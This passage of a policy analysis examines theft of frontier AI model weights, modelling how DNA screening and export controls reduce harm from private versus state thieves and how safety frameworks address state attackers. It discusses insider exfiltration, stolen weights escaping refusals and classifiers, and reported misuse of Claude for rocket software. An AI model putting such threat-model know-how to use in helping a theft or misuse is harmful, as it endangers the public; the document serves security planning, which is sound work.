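Three months may be too optimistic. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. It knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Some projects patch without announcing it, so both counts may be low. But as early as May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

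Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. But Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and they and Anthropic had released only about 9,300 patches by October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The figures come from just 33 organisations, and one patch can fix several flaws.

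A state that stole the model and ran it on the same public code would probably rediscover many of the flaws on that waiting list, although two searches never match exactly. It might not need to search, since an intruder who reached the weights might also reach the unpublished reports. Anthropic publishes only a coded fingerprint of each finding until the disclosure period ends, which hides the details from the public but not from someone inside its network. China could also learn of a flaw through its reporting rule if the flaw is reported to a company that supplies products in China.

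### Do defenders gain more in the long run?

Anthropic hopes AI will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage, and there are good reasons to think it could. A software company can check its code before releasing it, while an attacker usually has to wait for the finished product. One fix can protect millions of users. If models eventually find nearly every serious flaw before release, an attacker with a stolen model will find few left to exploit. The Firefox result suggests a well-staffed company can already make quick progress towards that goal.

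The evidence so far is less favourable. As Infosecurity Magazine notes, Microsoft concluded in its 2026 security report that attackers had gained the advantage by using AI to attack faster and on a larger scale. Many hospitals, small companies and public bodies run old equipment that no longer gets patches, or cannot spare the staff to install them. Patches can also help attackers by revealing the flaw, and Anthropic found criminals racing to exploit newly patched flaws before everyone had updated. Better code also would not stop an employee from giving away a password.

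In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the American security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust figures it will not explain. If he is right, restricted release gives defenders less of a head start, and they lose less if the weights are stolen. AISI's tests suggest otherwise for April, when Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at carrying out a whole attack, although that is a different skill from finding flaws. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April success rate.

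Whether defenders reach the long-run advantage also depends on who has the best models in the meantime. After a theft, defenders would keep their fixes and their access to the model. But the state that stole it would also use it against thousands of organisations that had not yet updated their software or had never been selected for early access. Defenders would regain the lead only with a better model that the state had not stolen.

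A stolen model therefore loses value as defenders catch up, so a theft is most dangerous in the model's first months. The damage could last much longer, because patching a vulnerability does not remove intruders who have already used it. Many experts believe that Chinese groups already position themselves inside foreign infrastructure so that they can disrupt it in a war, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

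## Weaker states and leaked copies: where chokepoints still count

Civilian chokepoints constrain weaker states and people who obtain leaked copies more than they constrain a major power working alone. Stealing well-guarded weights takes different abilities from building weapons without outside help. Russia probably has both. North Korea is far better at stealing than at manufacturing, so it has to buy abroad some of what a richer state makes at home, and foreign sellers and customs officers can obstruct those purchases. A stolen copy may also reach people who have neither a government's laboratories nor its legal cover.

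### Theft and weapons in four states

In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, and Russia a persistent and advanced one. It described North Korea's cyber program as "sophisticated and agile". It rated Iran's hackers as less capable. They have succeeded against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents such as Albania, but during the 12-day war of 2025 they struggled to stop Israeli cyberattacks or respond in kind.

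These general rankings don't measure who could copy a model. Chinese groups have shown the clearest interest in AI. Infosecurity Magazine cites Google research from September 2026 that found them targeting proprietary AI research and models, both at AI laboratories and at ordinary organisations that use AI. On 19 October the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI technology, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and credited its companies' progress to sustained investment in research.

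On biological weapons, the U.S. State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) covers all four states. Its findings, which concern 2024, differ in strength:

- Russia has an offensive program and can produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes.
- North Korea has a dedicated national program and can produce agents for military use.
- Iran has not given up its intention to do offensive research, and could turn civilian research to weapons if its leaders demanded it. The department does not know whether they have ordered officials to keep that option open.
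- China had a program until at least the late 1980s. Its military medical institutions now do toxin research that raises concern, but the department does not accuse China of running a weapons program today.

The department covers chemical weapons in a separate report. Washington accuses Iran, Russia, Syria and Burma of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to JNS's *US sanctions Iranian company with ties to chemical weapons program*. In July 2025, American diplomats repeated the charge against Iran to the OPCW's executive council and said that Iran was developing pharmaceutical-based agents as part of an active program (United States, *National Statement*, 2025). Washington also accuses Russia of repeatedly using riot control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine, Arms Control Today reports. North Korea never joined the convention and so cannot violate it, but South Korea's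 defence ministry has long estimated its stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes.

The accused governments reject these findings. China says it complies with the chemical convention. It declared a small former program in 1997, and OPCW inspectors had verified its dismantling in more than 500 inspections by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. Russia's foreign ministry called the 2021 edition of the compliance report "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia also accuses the United States of funding weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Ukraine denies this, and the UN said in March 2022 that it had no data on any such violation, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. Iran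 denies having a program, and North Korea denies having chemical or biological weapons.

The American findings come from a rival government that publishes little of its evidence, and Western intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002. The finding on Russia is the best supported, because President Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that the Soviet program had existed. The placings below are rough judgements based on all these sources.

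| State | Stealing well-guarded weights | Building weapons unaided | Likely dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Very strong | Strong, with an inherited Soviet program | Some items bought through intermediaries |
| China | Very strong | Strong industry, though no alleged current biological program | Perhaps Western scientific equipment |
| North Korea | Strong, especially through insiders | Moderate | Smuggled goods and foreign partners |
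| Iran | Moderate | Moderate, and probably weaker since the war of 2026 | Imports for its alleged chemical program |

The State Department wrote that China "probably is unable to make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation". If so, export controls on laboratory instruments could slow even the country with the most DNA providers. But the department gave no evidence for this claim, and its wording could mean that China must import the machines or only that it copies Western designs. Chinese universities and companies have bought such instruments for decades, and a state program could borrow them, much as Iraq took equipment from civilian sites. The controls would then mainly affect spare parts and the newest machines.

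Russia is not entirely self-sufficient either. In 2024 the United States sanctioned three organisations and two people that had procured items for military institutes involved in Russia's chemical and biological programs. It did not say what the items were or whether Russia could have made them.

Imports may be a bigger problem for Iran. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Tehran, urges governments to curtail Iranian purchases for the program. It adds that the United States and Israel may ultimately need to strike the program again, so FDD's analysts evidently don't expect trade restrictions to be enough.

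### North Korea

North Korea's hackers mostly steal money. They took at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to WorldECR's *North Korea stole $2.84b in crypto over 21 months* (2025). The figures come from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea. Most of the 2025 figure comes from one exchange theft that the FBI blamed on North Korea, so the income is irregular. The State Department later reported another $400 million, which brought the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

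North Korea places thousands of IT workers in foreign jobs under false identities. Copying guarded weights is different from emptying a cryptocurrency exchange, but insiders would help with both. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. He was a North Korean using a stolen identity, and the company found out when malicious software appeared on his new laptop. The U.S. Intelligence Community warns that North Korea's growing use of insiders threatens even targets with stronger defences. AI developers that have invested heavily in network security are targets of this kind, although nobody has publicly accused North Korea of stealing a frontier model.

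North Korea would have a use for a stolen model. The same assessment lists filling gaps in the country's weapons programs among the aims of its cyber espionage. North Korea would also have no serious difficulty running the model. A server that can hold a large model costs a few hundred thousand dollars, less than North Korea steals in an average day, although it would have to smuggle in the chips or rent them abroad under a false name.

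Physical goods are harder to get. The State Department believes North Korea can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins and can genetically alter organisms, partly because North Korea's academy of sciences has reported such work. But the department says the country keeps improving these abilities by procuring biological equipment and materials and by working with other countries on dual-use science. Foreign suppliers and licensing offices can therefore still refuse North Korea things it wants.

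Sanctions monitors have measured North Korea's thefts much more precisely than the effects of the controls. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* reports that the monitors found officials using stablecoins (cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar) to trade military equipment and raw materials such as copper for munitions. In March 2024, the UN's panel of experts reported one member state's estimate that cyber theft paid for about 40% of North Korea's weapons of mass destruction programs. These findings suggest that sanctions force the country to steal foreign currency and to pay brokers and launderers. They do not show how much more it pays for a given machine or how many months it waits.

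Higher prices alone are unlikely to stop a biological program. Adjusted for inflation, North Korea stole about ten times as much money in 2025 as Iraq spent on biological weapons in the last five years of its program. Most of the stolen money probably goes to missiles, nuclear weapons and the regime, though. The record of sanctions on North Korea's missile and nuclear programs is also discouraging. The Security Council passed ten resolutions against North Korea between 2006 and 2017. In the same years, North Korea tested six nuclear devices and, by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's count, more than 120 ballistic missiles.

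Other governments can also make smuggling unnecessary. The UN panel ended on 30 April 2024 because Russia had vetoed its renewal, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The 11 governments set up their own team that October, and its first report covered alleged unlawful military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026) that China remains North Korea's most important trading partner. If Russia or China chose to supply laboratory equipment, a European or Japanese company's refusal would matter much less.

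North Korea may be the state that civilian chokepoints constrain most, but it might also gain more from a stolen model than a stronger state would. Suppose it has a 60% chance of getting the goods and premises it needs, and its people then have a 40% chance of doing the work. Its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. If a stolen model raised its people's chance of doing the work to 60%, the overall chance would rise to 36%, a gain of 12 percentage points. A leading state with every material it needs and a 90% chance of doing the work could gain at most 10 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer should not treat a weaker thief as harmless just because it has trouble importing equipment.

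### How an order becomes a warning

An order that a chokepoint fails to stop may still reveal a weapons program. A seller may notice that the order is too large for the customer's business, or that the customer cannot explain why it needs a certain grade of equipment. One odd order usually has an innocent explanation, but it becomes an intelligence lead when the seller reports it and officials can compare it with other information, such as a refused licence in another country or a second purchase by the same intermediary. Analysts can then trace payments and shipments towards the real customer, and the combination of goods may show what that customer is trying to make.

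Libya's nuclear program ended partly because of such a trail. Libya bought centrifuge technology from a network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose brokers and workshops operated in several countries. American and British intelligence services penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia diverted to an Italian port. Libya was already holding secret talks about its weapons, and in December it announced it would give them up.

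The intelligence services had watched the network for years before they stopped that ship. Refusing an early order would have prevented one purchase and alerted the buyer. By waiting, they learned who else was involved, but they also let some goods reach the network's customers. Governments face this choice whenever they want both to block purchases and to collect intelligence.

Analysts can also misread a purchase. Iraq tried to buy aluminium tubes abroad for rockets. The CIA concluded they were for enriching uranium, and its mistake became part of the American case for the 2003 invasion.

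The warning depends on the order crossing a border, since a domestic supplier would report its suspicions to the government that runs the program. Other governments would have to learn of a domestic order from a spy or an intercepted message. They can also watch buildings by satellite, as the State Department's account of continuing renovation at Sergiev Posad suggests, but they could do that without any chokepoint. Foreign purchases are therefore more likely to expose North Korea or Iran than China or Russia.

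Even a good warning comes after the theft and cannot recover the weights. It may also reveal the weapons program without showing that a stolen model is helping. But it gives other governments time to cut off supplies, make a diplomatic demand or prepare medical defences. Against a nuclear power, they would have few stronger options than these.

### From the first thief to the next holder

Once a government has stolen a model, both it and the developer hold the weights, and the next thief can attack whichever guards them less well. The government may also have to share its copy widely to get much use from it. Infosecurity Magazine describes Chinese state-backed groups that share tools, intelligence and even access to victims across many teams. Tom Kellerman, a security executive quoted in the article, sees this coordination as a bigger Chinese advantage than the AI itself. If those teams shared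 a stolen model in the same way, many more people could copy it.

Some of the people with access to a stolen model would not be government employees. In February 2024, somebody published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for state clients, on a public website. Others may also hack for personal profit. In 2019, the security company FireEye reported that the Chinese group APT41 spied for the state and also stole from video game companies for its own gain. A hacker who already uses his employer's tools to make money on the side could use a stolen model the same way, or sell it.

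Khan's career shows that stolen designs can spread to other states. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from his employer in the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear program. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed, so the sales may have been state policy, private business or both.

A government might also give a copy to an armed group that it supports. Iran has supplied such groups with missiles and drones, and the U.S. Intelligence Community expects Iranian proxies to attempt cyber operations that are probably less technically advanced than Iran's own. A stolen model could narrow that gap. The group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write rocket software would presumably have welcomed a copy that Anthropic could not switch off. But the sponsor could not control how the group used the model,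 and the group might use it in an attack that brought retaliation on the sponsor. The group might also leak the model, ending the sponsor's exclusive access. Deliberate gifts of the best stolen model therefore seem less likely than leaks caused by carelessness or private greed.

### The Shadow Brokers

The best-known leak of secret digital tools began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The group tried to auction some of them, attracted little money and later released more for free. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it obtained the tools.

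On 14 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over other computers on a network. Microsoft had issued a fix on 14 March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. Many organisations had still not installed it on 12 May, when a malicious program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread by itself. WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

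NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread around the world using two leaked tools, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it collected from infected machines. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion and blamed the Russian military.

The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had used versions of some of the tools since at least March 2016, before the leak. It thought the group might have captured them from an NSA attack and rebuilt them. Criminals also used EternalBlue, for example to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but the best-documented later users were governments. If a model leaked from China's intelligence service, the next holder might likewise be North Korea, which would no longer need to get past the developer's security.

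Stolen weights could spread in much the same way. Tools and weights are both files, so they can be copied without removing the original, and the owner may not notice. Nobody can recall copies once they are public. The NSA is one of the best-funded intelligence agencies in the world, and a government that stole a model could not count on guarding it any better than the NSA guarded its tools.

Weights are much larger than hacking tools, but their size offers little protection against insiders. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home about 50 terabytes of data over two decades, the size of 25 such models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of giving any of it to the Shadow Brokers.

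The biggest difference is that no single fix protects against a leaked model. EternalBlue relied on one flaw, and a computer with Microsoft's fix was safe from it. No patch can remove the biological knowledge in a stolen model, and a model that finds software flaws can be used to look for another after each fix. The NSA also knew which flaw had leaked and could warn Microsoft. A government that stole a model and then lost control of it could warn others only by admitting the theft, so the developer might first learn of the leak when the weights appeared online.

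A leaked frontier model is harder to use than EternalBlue in some respects. EternalBlue ran on an ordinary computer, and WannaCry's makers built it into their program within weeks. A frontier model needs a powerful server, and a group that rents one leaves a customer record.

### What later holders would still need

A terrorist group with a leaked copy of weights stolen by a state would face nearly all the barriers that the state escaped, from DNA screening to the risk of a police search. Estimates of how well screening works against private attackers therefore still apply to such a group.

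Weaker governments that received a copy of the weights would have laboratories and legal cover but might still need foreign equipment, so export controls could delay or expose them.

The outside barriers are weakest against criminals who want the model for hacking, because they don't need a laboratory or any shipments. A leaked model with the abilities of Mythos or Astra could be useful to them the day they got it running.

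The time between theft and leak also matters. An October 2026 TrendAI study, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, found that Chinese developers are releasing increasingly capable open-weight models. Later holders would gain little from a leak if open-weight models had already matched the stolen one, but a leak within weeks of the theft would give them a model that no gang could otherwise obtain.

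## How much a chokepoint should lower the protection that weights need

A chokepoint that stops four in five private groups may stop only one in twenty governments. How much protection a developer can give up because of it depends on whether a private group or a government is likely to steal the weights, which depends on how well the developer already guards them. A simple model illustrates this, but its numbers are invented, so its results are not estimates of real risk.

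### A formula for expected harm

For each kind of thief, the model multiplies four quantities:

- T, the chance that this thief steals the weights in a given year, at a given level of security
- M, the chance that the thief then attempts an attack in which the model makes the difference
- g, the chance that the attempt gets past the chokepoint
- D, the damage if it does.

Adding up the results for all thieves gives the expected harm for the year:

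H = Σ T × M × g × D.

M leaves out attacks that the thief could have carried out just as well without the model, because better protection of the weights would not prevent them. The value of g can describe a single barrier, such as DNA screening, or the whole series of barriers that an attacker meets. Without a chokepoint g is 1, so the chokepoint credit is

credit = 1 − (harm with the chokepoint ÷ harm without it).

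Suppose there are two possible thieves, and a successful attack by either does one unit of damage (D = 1). The first is a non-state group with an M of 0.05 and a g of 0.2. That g is plausible because 28% of dangerous orders got through in the earlier example, where 80% of companies screened, and a private group would still need a laboratory and have to avoid arrest. The second is a state with an M of 0.02 and a g of 0.95. Its M is low because a government may hold back from such an attack or have other ways of getting a capable model, and its g is high because it can make or commandeer most of what the chokepoints guard.

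| Security | T, group | T, state | Harm without chokepoint | Harm with chokepoint | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0160 | 0.0077 | 52% |
| SL3 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0055 | 0.00485 | 12% |
| SL4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0010 | 0.00095 | 5% |

With weak security and no chokepoint, the group contributes 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0100 and the state 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.0060. The chokepoint cuts the group's contribution to 0.0020 but the state's only to 0.0057. This removes about half of the total harm, nearly all of it from the group.

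### Why better security shrinks the credit

The chokepoint works equally well in every row of the table, but the credit falls from 52% to 12% because the mix of thieves who get the weights changes. SL3 cuts the group's chance of theft by 95%, but the state's by only about 17%. Better security therefore mostly stops thieves whom the chokepoint would have stopped anyway, and leaves those who can get past both.

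The credit can also be written as a weighted average. Each thief counts in proportion to s, its share of the harm without the chokepoint:

credit = Σ s × (1 − g).

With weak security, the group causes 62.5% of that harm, so the credit is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.05, or 52%. At SL3, the group's share falls to about 9%, so the credit is much closer to the state's 5%.

This selection effect occurs only when a chokepoint constrains some thieves more than others. Suppose quick patching blocks 30% of cyberattacks, whether a gang or a government launches them. Then g is 0.7 for both thieves and the credit is 30% in every row, so a developer could still count on it when defending against states. An early theft raises g, though, because it shortens the defenders' head start on patching. The need for fissile material is a more dependable barrier, but only against governments that have no stocks.

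### What SL4 is still worth

A developer at SL3 deciding whether to pay for SL4 needs to know how much harm the move would prevent, which the credit alone does not show. Without the chokepoint, the move would cut expected harm from 0.0055 to 0.0010, a reduction of 0.0045. With the chokepoint, it would cut expected harm from 0.00485 to 0.00095, a reduction of 0.0039. The chokepoint therefore reduces the benefit of state-level protection by only 13%.

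If one unit of damage were $100 billion, SL4 would be worth $450 million a year without DNA screening and $390 million with it. A developer that would have paid $400 million for SL4 without screening could reasonably decline if screening were in place. If the price were $200 million, screening should not affect the decision.

The chokepoint weakens the case for SL3 far more than the case for SL4. It cuts the harm prevented by moving from weak security to SL3 by 73%, from 0.0105 to 0.00285, because barriers to private attackers are a fairly good substitute for security against them. SL3 is still necessary, because a system that a crime syndicate can break into cannot withstand a state's standard operations, and developers also want to protect their investment. But with the chokepoint, moving to SL3 prevents less harm than moving from SL3 to SL4, whereas without it, the move to SL3 prevents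 more than twice as much.

### Weaker states and leaked copies

The result depends heavily on the state's g. If the likely thief is a government that has to smuggle in equipment, with a g of 0.6, the credit at SL3 rises from 12% to 44%. The saving from SL4 falls to 0.0025, so there would be a real case for letting export controls and similar barriers replace some security.

But a developer cannot choose which government attacks it. If the 0.25 chance of state theft at SL3 consists of 0.20 from a self-sufficient power and 0.05 from the weaker state, the credit is 18%. To justify the 44%, the developer would need good reason to think that the strongest cyber powers would not attack it.

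Leaks also raise the credit. If there is a 20% chance that the state's copy reaches a non-state group, that group has a 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 chance of getting the weights this way, five times its chance of stealing them directly. Harm at SL3 is then 0.0080 without the chokepoint and 0.00535 with it, so the credit is 33%.

A developer worried about leaks does not need less security. With the chokepoint in place, the saving from SL4 rises from 0.0039 to 0.0043, because preventing the state's theft also prevents the leak. The chokepoint removes a larger share of the harm, but there is more harm to remove. A high credit shows that the chokepoint is useful, but the case for SL4 can still grow stronger.

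The chokepoint may also work less well against a group that gets its copy from a government, because the government could also give it practical help. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that war zones spread skills that published AI models cannot supply, such as how to evade countermeasures. They point to Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks had increased before those reports appeared, so the training may not explain the rise. They say that human skill has spread so far, not AI knowledge. If a government's help raised the g of groups with leaked copies from 0.2 to 0.5, the credit would fall back from 33% to 24%.

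### The errors of averaging and double counting

The most tempting error is to use one average credit for all thieves. Chokepoints remove 52% of the expected harm when weights are weakly guarded. A developer that applied this figure to the decision about moving to SL4 would value the move at about 0.0022 instead of the true 0.0039, underrating state-level protection by more than 40%.

Published forecasts could mislead a developer in this way. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts lowered their forecasts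 almost to the original level if they assumed protective measures, including mandatory DNA screening and safeguards on the models.

The forecast covers epidemics from any human source and estimates the measures' combined effect, so it doesn't justify a credit of nearly 100% against the added risk from stolen weights, the case a security team is planning for. A thief who runs the weights himself escapes refusals and classifiers, which are one of the main parts of the package. The remaining protection is mostly screening, which does little against a state that makes its own DNA.

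Counting the same barrier twice is harder to notice. Suppose a developer asks biologists how likely a group with the stolen model is to attempt a serious attack. They answer 5%, partly because they expect most groups to give up when they cannot buy the DNA. If the developer then multiplies by a g of 0.2 for DNA screening, it counts that obstacle in both M and g and underestimates the harm from such groups. To prevent this, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, leave a step out of their models if it would fail for the same reason as an earlier one.

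Several barriers can also fail together. Suppose there are three chokepoints, and half of the governments that might steal weights make everything at home and pass all three. The other half have to import and have an even chance of passing each one. On average, governments pass any single chokepoint 75% of the time. The chance of passing all three is 56%, because the first half always pass and the second half pass 12.5% of the time. Multiplying the averages (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) would underestimate this chance at 42%. More chokepoints would widen the gap, because the product would keep shrinking towards zero while the self-sufficient half still passed every time.

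In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest handling such cases by adding the common cause to the model. An attacker's skill, for example, affects many steps of an attack. For a state program, the common causes are domestic industry and authority over domestic companies. Calculating harm separately for each kind of thief is a crude way of doing the same thing, and it works only if the categories are narrow enough. A "states" category that includes both China and North Korea is too broad.

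### Published models that separate attackers

The nearest published equivalent covers cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine scenarios around RAND's attacker classes, from phishing by an OC1 amateur to espionage by an OC5 service. For each scenario, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage.

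Murray and colleagues found that AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with no clear link between an attacker's class and the size of the increase. For OC5 espionage, the expected damage fell. These results are only weak evidence for a very low M for the most capable states. Human experts made the estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, while a language model simulated five cybersecurity experts for the other eight. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, where the humans expected far larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues think the fall in the espionage scenario came partly from the way the simulated experts estimated ranges, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also considered the AI systems of 2025, before any model had completed AISI's simulated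 network attack.

Their calculation has no equivalent of T because they assume that attackers already have unrestricted access to the model. They say a fuller version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets such access. They left that factor out because attackers could still trick even the leading models into helping, but they expect it to matter more as safeguards improve. When a developer has strong safeguards, theft becomes one of the main ways to get unrestricted access, so T would account for much of the missing factor.

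*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds up the expected harm from different kinds of attack and subtracts the harm that would occur without AI, much as M leaves out attacks that do not need the model. It also adjusts for how a developer releases a model. Public access through the developer's own servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and open weights can count as more, since anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards. A thief can do the same with stolen weights, but may be the only one who can.

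They acknowledge that they give every class of attacker the same chance of completing a given step of an attack, and that they ignore links between the steps. Those simplifications may be acceptable for their purpose, comparing the risk thresholds of different AI companies. But they would be serious flaws in calculating how much a chokepoint should lower the protection that weights need, because the difference between attackers determines that result.

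In biology, risk models focus on private attackers. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the path to an attack into stages with six parameters. IFP's model of DNA screening assumes an attacker who fears the police. Both could help estimate g for a non-state group, but not for a government.

GovAI also expects that future AI systems may help attackers get around defences such as DNA screening, so any fixed value of g could become too low. If the stolen model doubled the group's g to 0.4, the credit under weak security would drop from 52% to 39%. At SL3 it would drop only from 12% to 10%, because the group causes little of the remaining harm.

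### Unknown inputs

Nobody knows the value of T for any developer. The closest thing to a source is RAND's table of which attackers could carry out which kinds of theft. Its scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND describes its attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum, so an unusually capable criminal gang might get past SL3 defences more often than the example assumes.

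Uncertainty about T can affect the saving more than the chokepoint does. The example assumes that SL4 cuts the state's chance of theft from 0.25 to 0.05. If SL4 cut that chance only to 0.15, perhaps because the state treated the theft as a top priority, the saving with the chokepoint would fall from 0.0039 to 0.0020, a drop of about half, compared with the 13% change due to the chokepoint.

Damage estimates are uncertain even for cybercrime, which has the best records. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure. If D is wrong by the same factor for every thief, the error cancels out of the credit but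 still changes how much is worth spending on security.

D may also differ between thieves, since a government would usually want a weapon it could control and some private attackers would not care about control. If a successful attack by the group did ten times as much damage as one by the state, the credit at SL3 would rise to 42.5%. The saving from SL4 would rise too, from 0.0039 to 0.0048, because SL4 would also stop the few groups that still got past SL3.

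The four quantities also influence one another. A group that expects to fail at the chokepoint may never try to steal the weights, which lowers its T and M as well as its g. The example therefore probably understates how much chokepoints achieve against private groups, though it is less likely to do so for a state that knows it can make what it needs. The calculation also treats each year separately, but a thief keeps the stolen copy, so M should cover every attack the thief might attempt until the AI model is out of date.

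Expert review can catch some bad inputs. As a test, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. But he was only one reviewer, and his field has many recorded attacks to compare estimates against. A reviewer of a state's M would have no such record, because no public case shows a government using stolen frontier weights to attack anyone.

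M is also the input that could most easily overturn the case for SL4. Lowering the state's M from 0.02 to 0.002 would reduce the saving from SL4 from 0.0045 to 0.0009 without the chokepoint, and from 0.0039 to about 0.0005 with it. A developer who believes that governments would almost never use a stolen model this way has a much stronger argument for stopping at SL3 than one who relies on DNA screening.

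## How safety frameworks treat the state thief, and the dispute over it

In a safety framework, an AI developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it would then want in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks, and none of them lowers its standard of weight protection to account for barriers such as DNA screening or export controls. All three distinguish between kinds of attacker, mostly by their money and expertise.

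### Karnofsky's novice and state program

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) contains the clearest comparison of a novice with a state. It proposes six "tripwires", AI abilities that should oblige a developer to have costly safeguards ready. Karnofsky wrote it at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.

One tripwire is a model whose advice can give people with a college education but no relevant expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky notes that this danger also depends on society's defences. He thinks tight enough restrictions on precursors and on technologies such as DNA synthesis might contain it.

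Another tripwire is a model that could bring several moderately resourced state weapons programs up to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023. Here Karnofsky lists only two safeguards: stopping users from getting dangerous help out of the model, and keeping the weights secure. He adds that both might have to be stronger than for the novice, because a state program could support attempts to trick or steal the model. He does not mention precursors or DNA synthesis again.

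Karnofsky doesn't explain the omission and calls his paper a sketch, so the omission is not a finding that such barriers fail against states. But the difference makes sense, because the novice has to buy what he needs from strangers, while the state program already has premises and staff and mainly lacks the best experts. Karnofsky also thinks a model would suit a secret project, since using one could be easier and less risky than recruiting top scientists.

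His method allows for outside defences, because he wants a tripwire only where the damage would stay high after society had reacted. If a model helped fraudsters, for example, banks would probably improve their fraud detection before the losses became too large. A developer could make the same argument about DNA screening, but in the case of a state thief, it would have to show that screening still works when the customer is a government.

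Karnofsky suggests testing whether a model has crossed the state tripwire by giving it to people similar to the staff of a second-tier weapons program and setting them harmless tasks that normally require top experts. His precedent is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which an American weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, and they produced a credible design.

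Two more tripwires concern hacking. The first is a model that could bring a moderately resourced state's remote hacking up to the level of the top intelligence services. Karnofsky names stealing future model weights as one use of such a model, so one successful theft could make the next easier. The second is a model that greatly speeds up the discovery of valuable software flaws, which he thinks a state with stolen weights could exploit in private. He thinks the case for very high damage is weaker here than for some other tripwires.

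### Anthropic's thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, matches CB-1 to known weapons and CB-2 to novel ones.

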